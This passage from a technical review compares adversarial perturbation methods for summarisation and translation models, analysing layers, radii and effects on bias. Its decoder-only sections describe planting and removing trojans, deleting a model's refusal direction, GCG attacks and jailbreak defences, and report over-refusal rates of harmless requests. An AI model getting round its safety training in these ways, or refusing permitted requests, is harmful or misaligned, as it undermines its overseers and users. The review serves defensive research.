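where the matrix *F* describes how sensitive the predictions are in each direction. A 512-token article in BART-large has 524,288 embedding entries. If the predictions respond equally to 1,000 directions and not at all to the rest, random noise causes on average 1/524 of the divergence of an attack of the same length. Noise about 23 times as long would make up the difference. R3F can use longer noise because it has no reason to keep to an attack's radius, and repeated draws eventually cover all the sensitive directions.

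Random changes to whole words are another alternative. Sato, Suzuki and Kiyono (2019), in *Effective Adversarial Regularization for Neural Machine Translation*, had reported that adversarial perturbations of word embeddings consistently improved translation. Takase and Kiyono compared this method with word dropout, which replaces random word embeddings with zeros. The table gives average BLEU scores:

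| Training data and model | No perturbation | Adversarial | Word dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 million pairs, base | 26.59 | 26.72 | 26.67 |
| 4.5 million pairs, big | 26.88 | 27.34 | 27.52 |
| With 20 million synthetic pairs, larger | 29.02 | 29.43 | 29.78 |
| 160,000 pairs, small | 35.22 | 36.09 | 35.64 |

With the big model, adversarial training processed text at a third of the speed of word dropout and scored lower. It was clearly better only with the smallest dataset. Even there, word dropout reached 36.06 when it ran for twice as many updates, which took about as long as adversarial training.

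When Takase and Kiyono trained summarisation models on up to 17.1 million pairs of news sentences and headlines, the adversarial training loss exploded with every random seed they tried. Replacing random words raised ROUGE-L on Gigaword from 36.21 to 36.93. The failed runs used a consistency loss, so such a loss does not guarantee stable training. But Takase and Kiyono reused their settings from translation and were unable to search for better ones. They also trained from scratch, while Wu and colleagues started from a pretrained BART.

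*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, similarly describes regularisation as usually requiring less computation than adversarial training but sometimes being less effective against targeted attacks. Random noise is therefore the better method to try first when the main goal is better summaries.

### One attack step or several

More steps should find a more damaging perturbation, and with enough steps the search seems reliable on text. Zhu and colleagues ran PGD on the word embeddings of a RoBERTa text classifier from 100 random starting points, with a radius of 1% of the length of the embedding matrix. The final losses were almost the same each time. This extends Mądry and colleagues' finding on images to text classification, but it doesn't show that one or two steps are enough.

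A stronger attack does not always produce a more robust model. Zhu and colleagues also compared training on the final PGD perturbation alone with FreeLB, which averages the loss along the way. They then measured the largest rise in loss that a 2,000-step attack could cause:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | PGD | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (RTE) | 0.00051 | 0.00047 | 0.00030 |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 0.00061 | 0.01282 | 0.00014 |
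| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.0102 | 0.0057 | 0.0036 |

On CoLA, the PGD-trained model was about 20 times as sensitive as the ordinary one. Its loss on unperturbed sentences was more than 80 times as high, even though the comparison included only sentences that all the models classified correctly. Training only at the end of the search, as AdvSumm does, is therefore risky, though averaging seems to reduce the risk. However, these results are for classification, and FreeLB did not show the same advantage in Wu and colleagues' summaries.

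For summarisation, Wu and colleagues tried a second AdvGrad step on the decoder side only. It improved ROUGE-L when they perturbed the word embeddings or the outputs of layers 2 and 4, but made no difference or lowered the score at layers 6, 8 and 10. They judged one step sufficient for their main experiments.

With these settings, the second step mostly replaces the first instead of refining it. After one step, the perturbation has a length of 0.2. If the second gradient is perpendicular to the first, adding a step of 0.4 and shortening the result back to 0.2 leaves 0.18 along the new direction and 0.09 along the old one. Smaller steps might give a different result. The experiment also provides little evidence about AdvSumm, because it did not include a second step on the encoder side.

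### Treating the perturbed vector as a wrong sentence

AdvSeq and AdvSumm both assume that slightly perturbing a representation does not change its meaning, so the output should stay the same. CLAPS, the contrastive method of Lee and colleagues, assumes that some perturbations do change the meaning, and trains the model to recognise the resulting representations as wrong.

CLAPS perturbs *D*, the decoder's final states for the reference text, just before the layer that assigns probabilities to words. To create a wrong example, which Lee and colleagues call an imposter, it takes one step that makes the reference less likely:

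$$\tilde{D} = D - \varepsilon\, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_D \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

A small network then averages the encoder output into a single vector $z_x$ and the decoder states into another, $z_y$. Training maximises

$$\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_x, z_y)/\tau)}{\sum_{z} \exp(\text{sim}(z_x, z)/\tau)},$$

where "sim" is the cosine similarity, τ is 0.1, and the sum runs over the imposter and the references of other texts in the batch. This pulls the source and its reference together and pushes the wrong examples away.

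The imposter matters because unrelated references are too easy to tell apart. If 16 of them each have a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the source, they contribute about 43 to the sum. A single imposter with a similarity of 0.7 contributes about 1,097, so nearly all the training signal goes into separating it from the source.

CLAPS also creates correct examples, called distant-targets, in two steps. The first step, of fixed length, moves *D* away from the source in the contrastive space. The second lowers the KL divergence between the new predictions and the original ones. The model learns to place the result close to the source, and the full objective also penalizes the KL divergence.

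The distant-targets keep their meaning when converted back to words and the imposters don't, as in the earlier board-game example. For the translation "Hillary's struggle was more attractive", the distant-target is "Hilary's fight was more attractive" and the imposter is "Thearies' battle fight has attractive appealing". In a question about an American football player, the distant-target changes "make" to "record", while the imposter begins "What much tackle did was Miller". The imposters are ungrammatical as well as wrong, so the model may learn to reject broken English more than false statements.

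Lee and colleagues fine-tuned T5-small on XSum and on Romanian-English translation:

| Training method | XSum, ROUGE-L | Translation, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.16 | 32.43 |
| R3F | 29.76 | 32.99 |
| Contrastive, unrelated references only | 29.41 | 32.03 |
| CLAPS, imposters only | 30.74 | 32.55 |
| CLAPS, distant-targets only | 30.42 | 33.50 |
| CLAPS, both | 30.59 | 33.96 |

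Imposters alone gave the best ROUGE-L on XSum. In translation, they added only 0.12 BLEU to ordinary fine-tuning, and most of the improvement came from the distant-targets. In a blind test with 20 summaries, 70% of the judges preferred CLAPS's summaries to the ordinary model's. *CoNT* (2022), a later contrastive method, describes CLAPS as the previous best of its kind.

Lee and colleagues contrast their approach with training a model to be invariant to adversarial examples, but the two are compatible because they perturb different parts of the model. A perturbed source representation still passes through the decoder, which can learn to ignore the change. After the decoder's final states, only one linear layer and a softmax remain. A step that lowers the reference's probability there changes the output almost directly, so it is nearly accurate to call the result a wrong sentence. Wu and colleagues'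 results fit this explanation, since AdvGrad's ROUGE-L dropped sharply when they required the same output after perturbing the decoder's final states.

CLAPS also relies on invariance, since its distant-targets have to keep the original predictions. R3F, which trains for invariance to source-side noise, improved the same T5 model on both tasks. A model could in principle use both methods at once, although neither team tried this.

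The two methods would conflict if they both labelled the same perturbed encoder output. Suppose *H* + δ lies close to the encoder output of an article that reports 19 deaths instead of 12. AdvSumm would still train the decoder to write "12", and so to disregard the number in the source. A contrastive method would treat the perturbed output and the summary containing "12" as a mismatch. The right label depends on whether the perturbation changed a fact, which can't be determined from the loss or the length of δ.

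## Which layer to perturb

AdvSumm perturbs the encoder output, but the same search works on the vectors at any layer. Two teams compared layers in encoder-decoder models, one for summarisation and one for translation. Both got better scores from the middle of the encoder than from its upper end, but neither team compared the layers on resistance to attack.

### BART layer by layer

AdvGrad normally perturbs the word embeddings in both the encoder and decoder of BART-large. Each has 12 layers. Layer 0 refers to the word embeddings and layer 12 to the final output, which in the encoder is the encoder output *H*. Wu and colleagues tested whether perturbing higher layers would work better by moving one perturbation up through the even-numbered layers, keeping the other at the word embeddings, and measuring ROUGE-L on XSum.

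In both the encoder and the decoder, ROUGE-L rose as the perturbation was moved up to layer 8, then fell at later layers. It dropped sharply at the decoder's last layer, where a perturbation affects only the final word prediction. The encoder output is a less extreme case because all 12 decoder layers process it and can learn to tolerate the change.

The differences between encoder layers are probably small. At layer 0, adding the source perturbation improved ROUGE-L by only 0.11 points over the decoder-side perturbation alone. The encoder sweep measures how this gain changes at higher layers.

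The sweep may also have put some layers at a disadvantage, because Wu and colleagues report a single radius, 0.2 for the whole sequence, although vectors differ in size from layer to layer. If BART-large's encoder output has a standard deviation of 0.2, like BART-base's, this radius moves each entry of a 512-token article by an average of 0.14% of a standard deviation. AdvSumm's radius moves each entry by 5% of a standard deviation. The encoder output might have scored better with a larger radius.

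### Random layers in translation

Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one that built SummAttacker, call their translation method manifold adversarial augmentation. It picks a new layer at random for each perturbation. One training step goes as follows:

1. Pick an encoder layer between 0 and a chosen maximum, and a decoder layer in the same way.
2. Compute the gradient of the ordinary translation loss with respect to the vectors at each of those layers.
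3. Perturb the vector at each position *i* by

$$\delta_i = \gamma\, \eta_i\, g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient at that position, γ sets the overall strength, and $\eta_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

4. Run the remaining layers on the perturbed vectors, and penalise the KL divergence between the resulting prediction and the original one.

The random numbers come from a Beta distribution, whose two parameters determine where between 0 and 1 the values concentrate. With both set to 0.5, as on the encoder side, about 20% of the values fall below 0.1 and another 20% above 0.9. This leaves some tokens almost unchanged and perturbs others at nearly full strength. It is meant to imitate word-swap attacks, which change only some words. On the decoder side, the parameters are 0.3 and 0.7, which lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.3.

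Unlike AdvSumm and AdvGrad, the method does not normalise the gradient or take its sign. A sentence that the model already translates well has small gradients and so receives a small perturbation.

To see whether depth matters, the team also trained models with the perturbation only at the word embeddings. The table shows average BLEU scores over five Chinese-English and two English-French test sets:

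| Training method | Chinese to English | English to French |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.3 | 39.3 |
| Perturbed word embeddings | 46.3 | 42.1 |
| Perturbed random layers | 46.7 | 42.3 |

Perturbing random layers beat perturbing word embeddings on the validation set and every test set, but by a small margin of 0.09 to 0.71 points. Perturbing the word embeddings achieved about nine tenths of the total gain.

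Other settings affected results at least as much as the choice of layer. In English-French translation, raising the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.7 to 1 improved the two test scores by 0.89 and 0.40 points, while perturbing random layers instead of word embeddings improved them by 0.18 and 0.29.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because the random-layer version both perturbs deeper layers and varies the layer from step to step. The variation alone might help. This version also still perturbs the word embeddings a quarter of the time, if all layers from 0 to 3 are equally likely.

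Chen and colleagues then varied the highest layer that the method could pick. Their Transformer has six encoder and six decoder layers, and they kept the maximum on the other side at 3. These are BLEU scores on the Chinese-English validation set:

| Highest layer allowed | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.55 | 48.40 |
| 2 | 48.72 | 48.78 |
| 3 | 49.43 | 49.43 |
| 4 | 49.15 | 48.78 |
| 5 | 48.76 | 48.65 |
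| 6 | 48.60 | 48.32 |

The best range of layers ends halfway up both the encoder and the decoder. However, the last row doesn't show how well perturbing only the encoder output would work, because that layer is chosen in only one draw out of seven.

Part of the peak is probably due to chance. If each score were the average of the scores the allowed layers would get alone, layer 3 would have to score 51.6 and layer 4 only 48.0, an implausible gap between neighbours. The models in this test also seem to have used the full method, which includes mixup, a technique that blends the hidden vectors of two sentences and trains the model to blend its predictions in the same proportion. Higher layers may work poorly for mixup but still be suitable for adversarial perturbation.

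### What these comparisons measure

Both teams scored outputs on unaltered texts, so their results suggest which layers to perturb for the best summaries and translations, but not which to perturb to make a model hardest to attack or least biased. Wu and colleagues also attacked their finished models with word swaps, but that test compared training methods, not layers.

The best layer to perturb for performance on clean text may not be the best for robustness. A perturbation that barely affects the output can improve ROUGE slightly by acting as mild regularisation, while a more damaging one might lower ROUGE but still make the model more resistant to attacks. AdvSumm makes this kind of trade-off, producing summaries that are less slanted but score lower on ROUGE.

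Both methods also use a consistency loss, which AdvSumm does not. The choice of loss made a large difference to AdvGrad at the word embeddings, so the best layer could also depend on the loss.

### Middle layers or the encoder output

Chen and colleagues conjecture that higher layers represent meaning more abstractly, so a small change there can stand in for many rewordings of a sentence. These could include insertions, deletions and changes of word order, which word-swap attacks cannot produce. The conjecture explains why perturbing hidden layers might work better than perturbing word embeddings, but not why the middle layers should work better than the top, where the representation is the most processed.

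A better argument for perturbing a middle layer is that only the layers above a perturbation receive perturbed vectors and learn to process them. Perturbing at layer 8 of BART's encoder trains four encoder layers and the whole decoder to do this. Perturbing the encoder output trains only the decoder to do it, although the encoder still learns to produce a different *H*.

The upper encoder layers also reshape the perturbation. Self-attention spreads a change in one row to the others, and the final normalisation restores each row to its usual size. The decoder then receives a matrix that is probably more like the encoding of a real text than *H* + δ is. Normalisation has a tiny effect at AdvSumm's usual radius, where a perturbation of 5% of a standard deviation, if perpendicular to the row, lengthens it by about 0.1%. At ε = 0.1, the setting that ruined the summaries, a perpendicular perturbation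 lengthens the row by about 12%.

In T5 models, normalisation is a reason to prefer perturbing the encoder output, *H*. T5 normalises the input to each layer's calculations, but not the running total passed from one layer to the next. That total can grow during training, which makes a perturbation of fixed radius smaller relative to it. The last normalisation before *H* removes this growth, although its learned multipliers can still change the scale of *H*.

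Attacking the encoder output also takes less computation. By the earlier count for a 1,000-token article and a 25-token summary, one search step in BART-large adds about 43% to the computation of ordinary training at layer 8, compared with 15% at the encoder output. It is also simpler to program, since the encoder and decoder are already separate and neither needs internal changes.

The middle layers are therefore worth trying when the main goal is better summaries and there is plenty of time for training. For reducing bias, these two studies give no strong reason to move AdvSumm's perturbation. A fair test would set the radius at each layer to the same percentage of the vectors' standard deviation, then measure both ROUGE and bias.

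### Models without an encoder

Decoder-only models have no *H* for AdvSumm to perturb. Instead, each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l},$$

where $a^l$ comes from the layer's self-attention and $m^l$ from its small neural network. Latent adversarial training adds a perturbation to this stream at one or more layers.

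The last layer's output can't substitute for *H* because no later layer attends to it. Summary tokens draw on the source tokens through self-attention, and each layer attends to the output of the layer below. In a 32-layer model, 28 more layers can attend to a perturbation added after layer 4, but only one can attend to a perturbation added after layer 31. Changing the source vectors after layer 32 would affect the summary only through the last source token, whose vector is used to predict the first word.

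The closest equivalent of *H* is the keys and values that the model computes for the source tokens in all its layers. Perturbing these would keep AdvSumm's main saving, because the search would only have to rerun the model on the summary tokens. But there are many more of them than there are vectors in *H*, and they may not be the best target. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) reports consistently better results from perturbing the residual stream than from perturbing queries, keys and values.

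### The untargeted objective

Casper and colleagues use the same min-max objective as AdvSumm but apply it to the vectors at a hidden layer instead of *H*. The attack is untargeted, so it makes the correct output less likely without aiming for any particular wrong one.

They want to protect models from failures that developers haven't foreseen, including trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They reason that many failures are hard to provoke by searching over inputs but may be easier to provoke from inside the network. They don't expect real attackers to have access to the model's internal vectors.

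The text generation experiment used Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from 2023. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable answers and planted eight trojans. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 desirable answers while perturbing either the word embeddings or layer 4 of 32, and checked how well this removed the bad behaviour.

On BeaverTails, training at layer 4 gave a better trade-off between forgetting harmful answers and keeping good ones than training at the embeddings, but it removed the trojans less effectively. On a set of conversations from Anthropic, it removed the trojans more effectively and made no clear difference to the bad answers. Some settings strengthened the trojans, and random noise could too. Casper and colleagues warn that the method is sensitive to the choice of layer and that they know of no principled way to choose the radius.

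Language models tend to represent the decision to refuse a request along a few directions in their internal vectors, and an attacker with access to the weights can delete one. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that training at layer 4 had the side effect of concentrating about three quarters of the relevant variation in two directions. When they deleted each model's own refusal direction, the layer-4 model still refused 17% of requests, the original model 20%, and a model trained at the word embeddings 38%.

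### Layers and resistance to attack

Some evidence on layers and real attacks comes from *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, which trained decoder-only models to classify film reviews. For each model, it swept over layers and radii and kept the best combination. It then tested the classifiers against GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose extra tokens for the end of the text. The last three columns show how often the attack changed a correct label:

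| Model | Best layer | L2 radius | No defence | Word embeddings | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 32 | 1.0 | 97% | 8% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 8 of 36 | 1.5 | 99% | 35% | 10% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 4 of 24 | 0.5 | 97% | 19% | 14% |

Perturbing hidden layers worked better than perturbing word embeddings for all three models, but the choice of layer may not be the only cause. The hidden-layer version updated all the weights, while the embedding version trained small add-ons to a compressed model. The attack set had only 100 reviews, so the difference for Pythia is about five reviews. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was lower with hidden layers, at 95% to 96%, compared with 97% to 98% for embeddings.

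The best layers to perturb are early ones, between an eighth and a quarter of the way up the model. This fits the argument about how many later layers can process the perturbation. Each step of the search at these layers reruns most of the model, so eight steps take about two thirds of the training computation.

The perturbed layer can also be a later one. One version of the method reduces compute by freezing the model and training a small correction to its hidden vectors. For Pythia, this version perturbed layer 4 for film reviews, layer 12 for spam detection and layer 18 for a password-matching task.

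### Targeted attacks at several layers

Much recent work uses a targeted attack, which Abbas and colleagues credit to Sheshadri and colleagues in 2024. Each training example has a harmful request, a harmless answer *y* and a harmful answer *ỹ*. The version in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_2 < 6} \big[L(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y) - L(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y})\big].$$

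*f* is the part of the model below the perturbation and *g* is the part above it. The search pushes the model towards the harmful answer and away from the harmless one, and the weight update does the reverse. The paper applied this latent adversarial training at the word embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24 of four models, with 16 search steps. On three of the four, it made the model safer against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) than the paper's own method did at its safest setting. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods were about equally safe, but latent adversarial training did more damage to the model's general abilities.

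In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used the same radius and number of steps and added layer 30. They trained on 66 statements such as "I insult people" instead of harmful requests, and paired each statement with the answer "I do not agree with this statement". The attack pushed the model to agree.

After 30 training steps, Qwen3-8B gave almost no harmful answers to direct requests or under most of five jailbreak methods. But it refused 66% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, up from 53% before training. Standard targeted training on harmful requests raised that figure to 99% at a similar level of safety.

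The settings tuned on Qwen3-8B also worked on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B without adjustment. Perturbing several layers at once may make the choice of layer matter less than it did for Casper and colleagues, though the two teams also differed in their attacks, data and goals.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, adapted the method to stop models from revealing private details in a document. Their search changes a hidden layer to make the model disclose those details, and the outer problem is

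$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} -\log\big(1-P_\theta(\text{leak}\mid h+\delta)\big)\Big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\theta_0})\big],$$

where *h* is the hidden state and θ₀ stands for the weights before training. Unlike a consistency loss, the KL term compares the new model with the old one, to preserve general ability.

### What carries over to encoder outputs

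The targeted objective would transfer to a summariser easily. Suppose the next word of the reference is "English", and the model gives "English" a probability of 0.6 and "Indian" and "French" 0.2 each. An untargeted attack lowers the probability of "English" and doesn't distinguish between the other two. If the known bias is that the model guesses "Indian" from a name, a targeted attack can aim for that error. For a single word, the targeted objective reduces to

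$$L(y) - L(\tilde{y}) = s_{\tilde{y}} - s_y,$$

the difference between the decoder's scores for the two words, so "French" drops out. The disadvantage is that someone has to list the biased answers in advance, which AdvSumm doesn't require.

Duddu and He's KL term might help AdvSumm to preserve summary quality, but only if it left out the articles that trigger the bias.

Casper and colleagues keep perturbed values within the range of the unperturbed values in the same batch. This would rarely affect AdvSumm, because BART's encoder outputs have many outliers and their range is much wider than a step of 0.01.

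A mask is still necessary in a decoder-only model, and it must exclude the reference summary as well as padding because the source and summary share one sequence. Without the mask, the perturbation would also apply to the summary tokens, as it does in AdvGrad.

The perturbation radii don't transfer from one setup to another. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B both represent each token as a vector of 4,096 entries. An L2 radius of 6 allows an average change of 0.094 per entry if it applies to each token, but only 0.009 if it applies to a whole 100-token prompt. Judging whether either change is large also requires knowing the typical size of the residual stream.

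Layer numbers don't transfer between models, even when both are decoder-only. Layer 24 is almost at the top of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, but only a little past the middle of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42. The encoder output plays the same role in an encoder-decoder of any depth, so a developer who perturbs it has to tune the perturbation's radius but not its location.

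## Measured effects on bias and summary quality

Gupta and colleagues tested AdvSumm on two kinds of bias, nationalities guessed from people's names and emotional wording in summaries of political news. Both decreased substantially with BART-large, but the overall rate of wrong nationalities barely fell with Flan-T5-base. Every adversarially trained model also scored lower on ROUGE-1.

### Why robustness might reduce bias

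Gupta and colleagues argue that a biased model has learned a spurious correlation, such as one between Vietnamese names and Vietnamese nationality. The model makes mistakes about people who don't fit the correlation, so reducing bias requires it to generalise to them. They cite theoretical work linking adversarial training to better generalisation and conclude that it should reduce bias too. In their example, BART describes the same footballer as Indian when his name is Ram Gupta and Vietnamese when it is Minh Nguyen. A model that is robust to small changes in its input should give the same nationality both times.

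However, a small change to the text may cause a large change in *H*. A new name replaces several rows of the matrix, and Gupta and colleagues do not report whether the entries change by more than their radius of 0.01. The training data also does little to discourage the model from relying on names. When an article describes a player with a French name as French, the name and the description both indicate the right word. Adversarial training might teach the decoder to rely on the description because it is the stronger signal, but the objective does not guarantee this.

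### Nationalities guessed from names

The test data, Wiki-Nationality, comes from *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* by Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023). They collected the opening paragraphs of more than nine thousand Wikipedia biographies and replaced each person's name with one from another country, leaving the rest unchanged. When they renamed the French sprinter Antoine Richard "Naoki Tsukahara", BART wrote that he was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother, although the paragraph still said he was from France.

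Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their models on XSum and used Wiki-Nationality only for testing, with 71,763 altered biographies. They compared AdvSumm with plain fine-tuning and with back-translation, which paraphrases the training articles by translating them into German and back. This doubles the training set while keeping the reference summaries the same. The table shows the percentage of summaries that give a wrong nationality, by the origin of the new name:

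| Model | American | Asian | African | European | Overall | ROUGE-1 on XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.84 | 13.41 | 0.92 | 7.55 | 5.61 | 43.45 |
| BART, back-translation | 1.08 | 8.69 | 1.32 | 4.75 | 3.96 | 41.91 |
| BART, AdvSumm | 0.40 | 4.42 | 0.27 | 1.96 | 1.76 | 40.02 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.03 | 2.39 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 39.99 |
| Flan-T5, AdvSumm | 0.02 | 2.33 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 37.86 |

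AdvSumm cut BART's error rate by more than two thirds, while back-translation cut it by less than a third. But back-translation also lowered ROUGE-1 less, so the drop in error rate per ROUGE-1 point lost was almost the same, at 1.12 percentage points for AdvSumm and 1.07 for back-translation.

Asian names still caused the most errors with AdvSumm. Their error rate was 2.5 times the overall rate, compared with 2.4 times with plain BART. AdvSumm therefore made errors less common but no more evenly distributed. The error rate rose slightly for a few pairs of countries, such as Great Britain and Japan.

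With Flan-T5, the improvement of 0.04 percentage points is about 29 summaries out of 71,763, while ROUGE-1 fell by 2.13 points. The rate for African names rose from 0.06% to 0.16%. If these names make up about a fifth of the test set, that is an increase from roughly 9 summaries to 25, which a few names could explain.

Plain Flan-T5 also had about the same ROUGE-1 score as BART with AdvSumm, and less than half the error rate. On these figures, switching models would have reduced the bias more than adversarial training did. Gupta and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5's instruction tuning helps it avoid biases from pretraining.

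### Other ways to reduce the same errors

Flan-T5's rate may also be low because it copies more from the article. Ladhak and colleagues found that PEGASUS, a summariser that copies about eight words at a time, gave wrong nationalities for only 4.57% of Asian names, compared with 27.10% for BART, which copies about two words at a time. AdvSumm might likewise have made BART copy more, but Gupta and colleagues do not report how much their models copied.

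Simpler changes to fine-tuning also worked. Ladhak and colleagues trained only adapters, small modules inserted into a frozen BART, or only the decoder's last layer:

| Change to BART | Error rate before | Error rate after | Relative fall | ROUGE lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters only | 12.87% | 6.71% | 48% | 1.27 (ROUGE-L) |
| Last layer only | 12.87% | 4.55% | 65% | 3.75 (ROUGE-L) |
| Back-translation | 5.61% | 3.96% | 29% | 1.54 (ROUGE-1) |
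| AdvSumm | 5.61% | 1.76% | 69% | 3.43 (ROUGE-1) |

Training only the last layer more than doubled the average length of copied passages, but training adapters slightly reduced it, so more copying can't be the only way to lower the rate. Adapters seem to offer a good trade-off, but Gupta and colleagues tried neither method.

The two teams' starting rates differ by 7.26 percentage points, almost twice AdvSumm's improvement, even though both used BART fine-tuned on XSum. Their definitions don't explain the gap. Ladhak and colleagues counted only summaries that gave the new name's nationality. Gupta and colleagues describe counting any wrong nationality, which should produce a higher rate, but theirs was lower. Details of training and text generation evidently have a large effect on the rate.

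Both definitions also count a summary that omits the nationality as a success. A summary that says only "Naoki Tsukahara is a former athlete" contains no error, but it is less informative than one that correctly calls him French. Reporting the share of summaries that state the correct nationality would show whether AdvSumm made BART more accurate or just vaguer.

It is also unclear whether AdvSumm weakens the model's association between names and nationalities. Ladhak and colleagues had pretrained BART complete sentences of the form "[Name] is a citizen of …". It produced the expected country for 71% of Asian names but only 14% of American ones, and the nationalities it predicted most accurately were also those it hallucinated most often in summaries (a correlation of about 0.8). Repeating this kind of test after adversarial training would help show whether the model had lost the association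 or only stopped expressing it in summaries.

### Emotional wording in political summaries

The second test uses Multi-Neus, the dataset from the radius sweep. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022), a different team from the CLAPS team, introduced it in *NeuS*. Its groups of three articles and their expert-written neutral summaries come from the website AllSides.

| Model | Positive arousal | Negative arousal | Total arousal | ROUGE-1 |
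|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 1.33 | 0.76 | 2.09 | 45.94 |
| BART, back-translation | 1.40 | 0.77 | 2.17 | 46.51 |
| BART, AdvSumm | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 43.01 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.19 | 1.07 | 3.26 | 44.81 |
| Flan-T5, AdvSumm | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 41.07 |

AdvSumm lowered total arousal by 56% for BART and 74% for Flan-T5, but it also lowered ROUGE-1 by 2.93 and 3.74 points, respectively. These effects are large and, unlike the nationality results, appear in both models.

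Gupta and colleagues write that AdvSumm and back-translation both outperform Flan-T5, which they say supports the link between robustness and lower bias. But they applied back-translation to BART, not Flan-T5, and it raised arousal slightly compared with plain BART, from 2.09 to 2.17. This is modest evidence against the idea that any training for robustness reduces framing bias.

### What the arousal score measures

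The score uses a lexicon that rates words for valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). For a summary *s* and a neutral reference *r*, Lee and colleagues define it as

$$A(s, r) = \sum_{\substack{w \in s,\; w \notin r \\ v(w) < 0.35 \text{ or } v(w) > 0.65}} a(w),$$

where *v(w)* is a word's valence and *a(w)* its arousal. Words that also appear in the reference don't count, because a neutral report of a riot has to mention the riot. If the remaining emotional words have an average arousal of 0.6, BART's score of 2.09 corresponds to about 3.5 such words per summary and AdvSumm's 0.92 to about 1.5.

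The score does not adjust for length, so a summary half as long in the same style would score about half as much. An empty summary would get zero, the best possible score. In the radius sweep, the lowest arousal likewise came from nearly useless summaries.

Shorter summaries alone probably don't explain AdvSumm's result. If a 40-word summary shares 18 words with a 40-word reference, its ROUGE-1 score is 45. Cutting it to 20 words with 9 in common lowers the score to 30, a much bigger loss than AdvSumm's. The loss would be smaller if most of the missing words weren't in the reference, and the arousal score counts only words that aren't in the reference. Gupta and colleagues do not report the summary lengths that would settle the question.

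The drop in ROUGE-1 is a reason for caution, because the reference is the neutral text and a summary that moves towards it should usually share more words with it. Lei and Huang (2025), in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, gave summarisers a graph of the events in the three articles, including how the events relate and the moral judgements attached to them. With this graph, arousal in summaries from LED, an encoder-decoder, fell from 2.45 to 1.97 while ROUGE-1 rose from 40.30 to 42.96. AdvSumm reduced arousal much more, but its summaries shared fewer words with the neutral text.

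Human judgements only partly support the arousal score as a measure of bias. Lee and colleagues showed people 50 pairs of summaries, and in 80% of the pairs most judges found the summary with the higher arousal score more biased. But Lei and Huang's human raters gave summaries from GPT-4 and plain LED almost the same score for avoiding biased wording (80.77 and 81.58 out of 100), although GPT-4's arousal score was more than twice as high (5.34 against 2.45).

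Bang, Lee and Fung (2023), in *Mitigating Framing Bias with Polarity Minimization Loss*, trained BART to generate right-wing articles from left-wing ones and vice versa, alongside the usual summaries. Arousal fell from 2.53 to 1.78, and BLEU fell from 12.05 to 9.31. When people compared pairs of summaries, they judged the model's summary less biased in 53% of comparisons and rated the two equal in another 23%. Gupta and colleagues did no such human evaluation, so it is not known whether readers would find AdvSumm's summaries more neutral.

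The score also misses slant that comes from the choice of facts. In one example from Gupta and colleagues, their model wrote the headline "Trump to End DACA", while the neutral headline was "Reports Say DACA Is Over" and the text below was identical. The positive arousal score was zero, which they call "clearly wrong". *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) offers an alternative to word lists, a benchmark that labels whether XSum summaries contain framing. It has 15,499 examples annotated by a jury of models and 320 labelled by experts. The benchmark would suit AdvSumm well, since Gupta and colleagues already train on XSum.

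### Invented casualties

In another example, AdvSumm summarised a report of a shooting at a Texas church as "killing two people and wounding three others". The source article mentions two deaths but not the three wounded. Gupta and colleagues say that most of the remaining biased text comes from invented details like this.

Adversarial training might encourage such errors. If the perturbation hides some details of the article, the decoder can still lower its loss by writing details that are common in reports of shootings. One example can't show that this happened, especially without the plain model's summary of the same article. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully evaluate the effect on faithfulness.

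A lower arousal score doesn't guarantee that a summary is faithful to its source. When Lee and colleagues trained BART to write a neutral headline before the summary, arousal fell from 2.85 to 2.53, but FeQA also fell, from 58.50 to 45.95. FeQA measures agreement with the source by checking whether questions have the same answers in the summary and the source.

Gupta and colleagues explain the lower ROUGE scores by noting that adversarial training is known to reduce performance on unaltered data. That explanation is fair, but it conflicts with their claim to reduce bias "without compromising summarization quality". Wu and colleagues' AdvGrad raised ROUGE with a consistency loss and a much smaller perturbation, so the drop is not inevitable.

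### Missing controls

The experiments don't show that the *adversarial* direction of the perturbation matters. A control could randomly add or subtract 0.01 for each entry of *H* and leave everything else the same. Random noise has produced part of the benefit of adversarial training in other summarisation experiments, and it might do the same for bias here.

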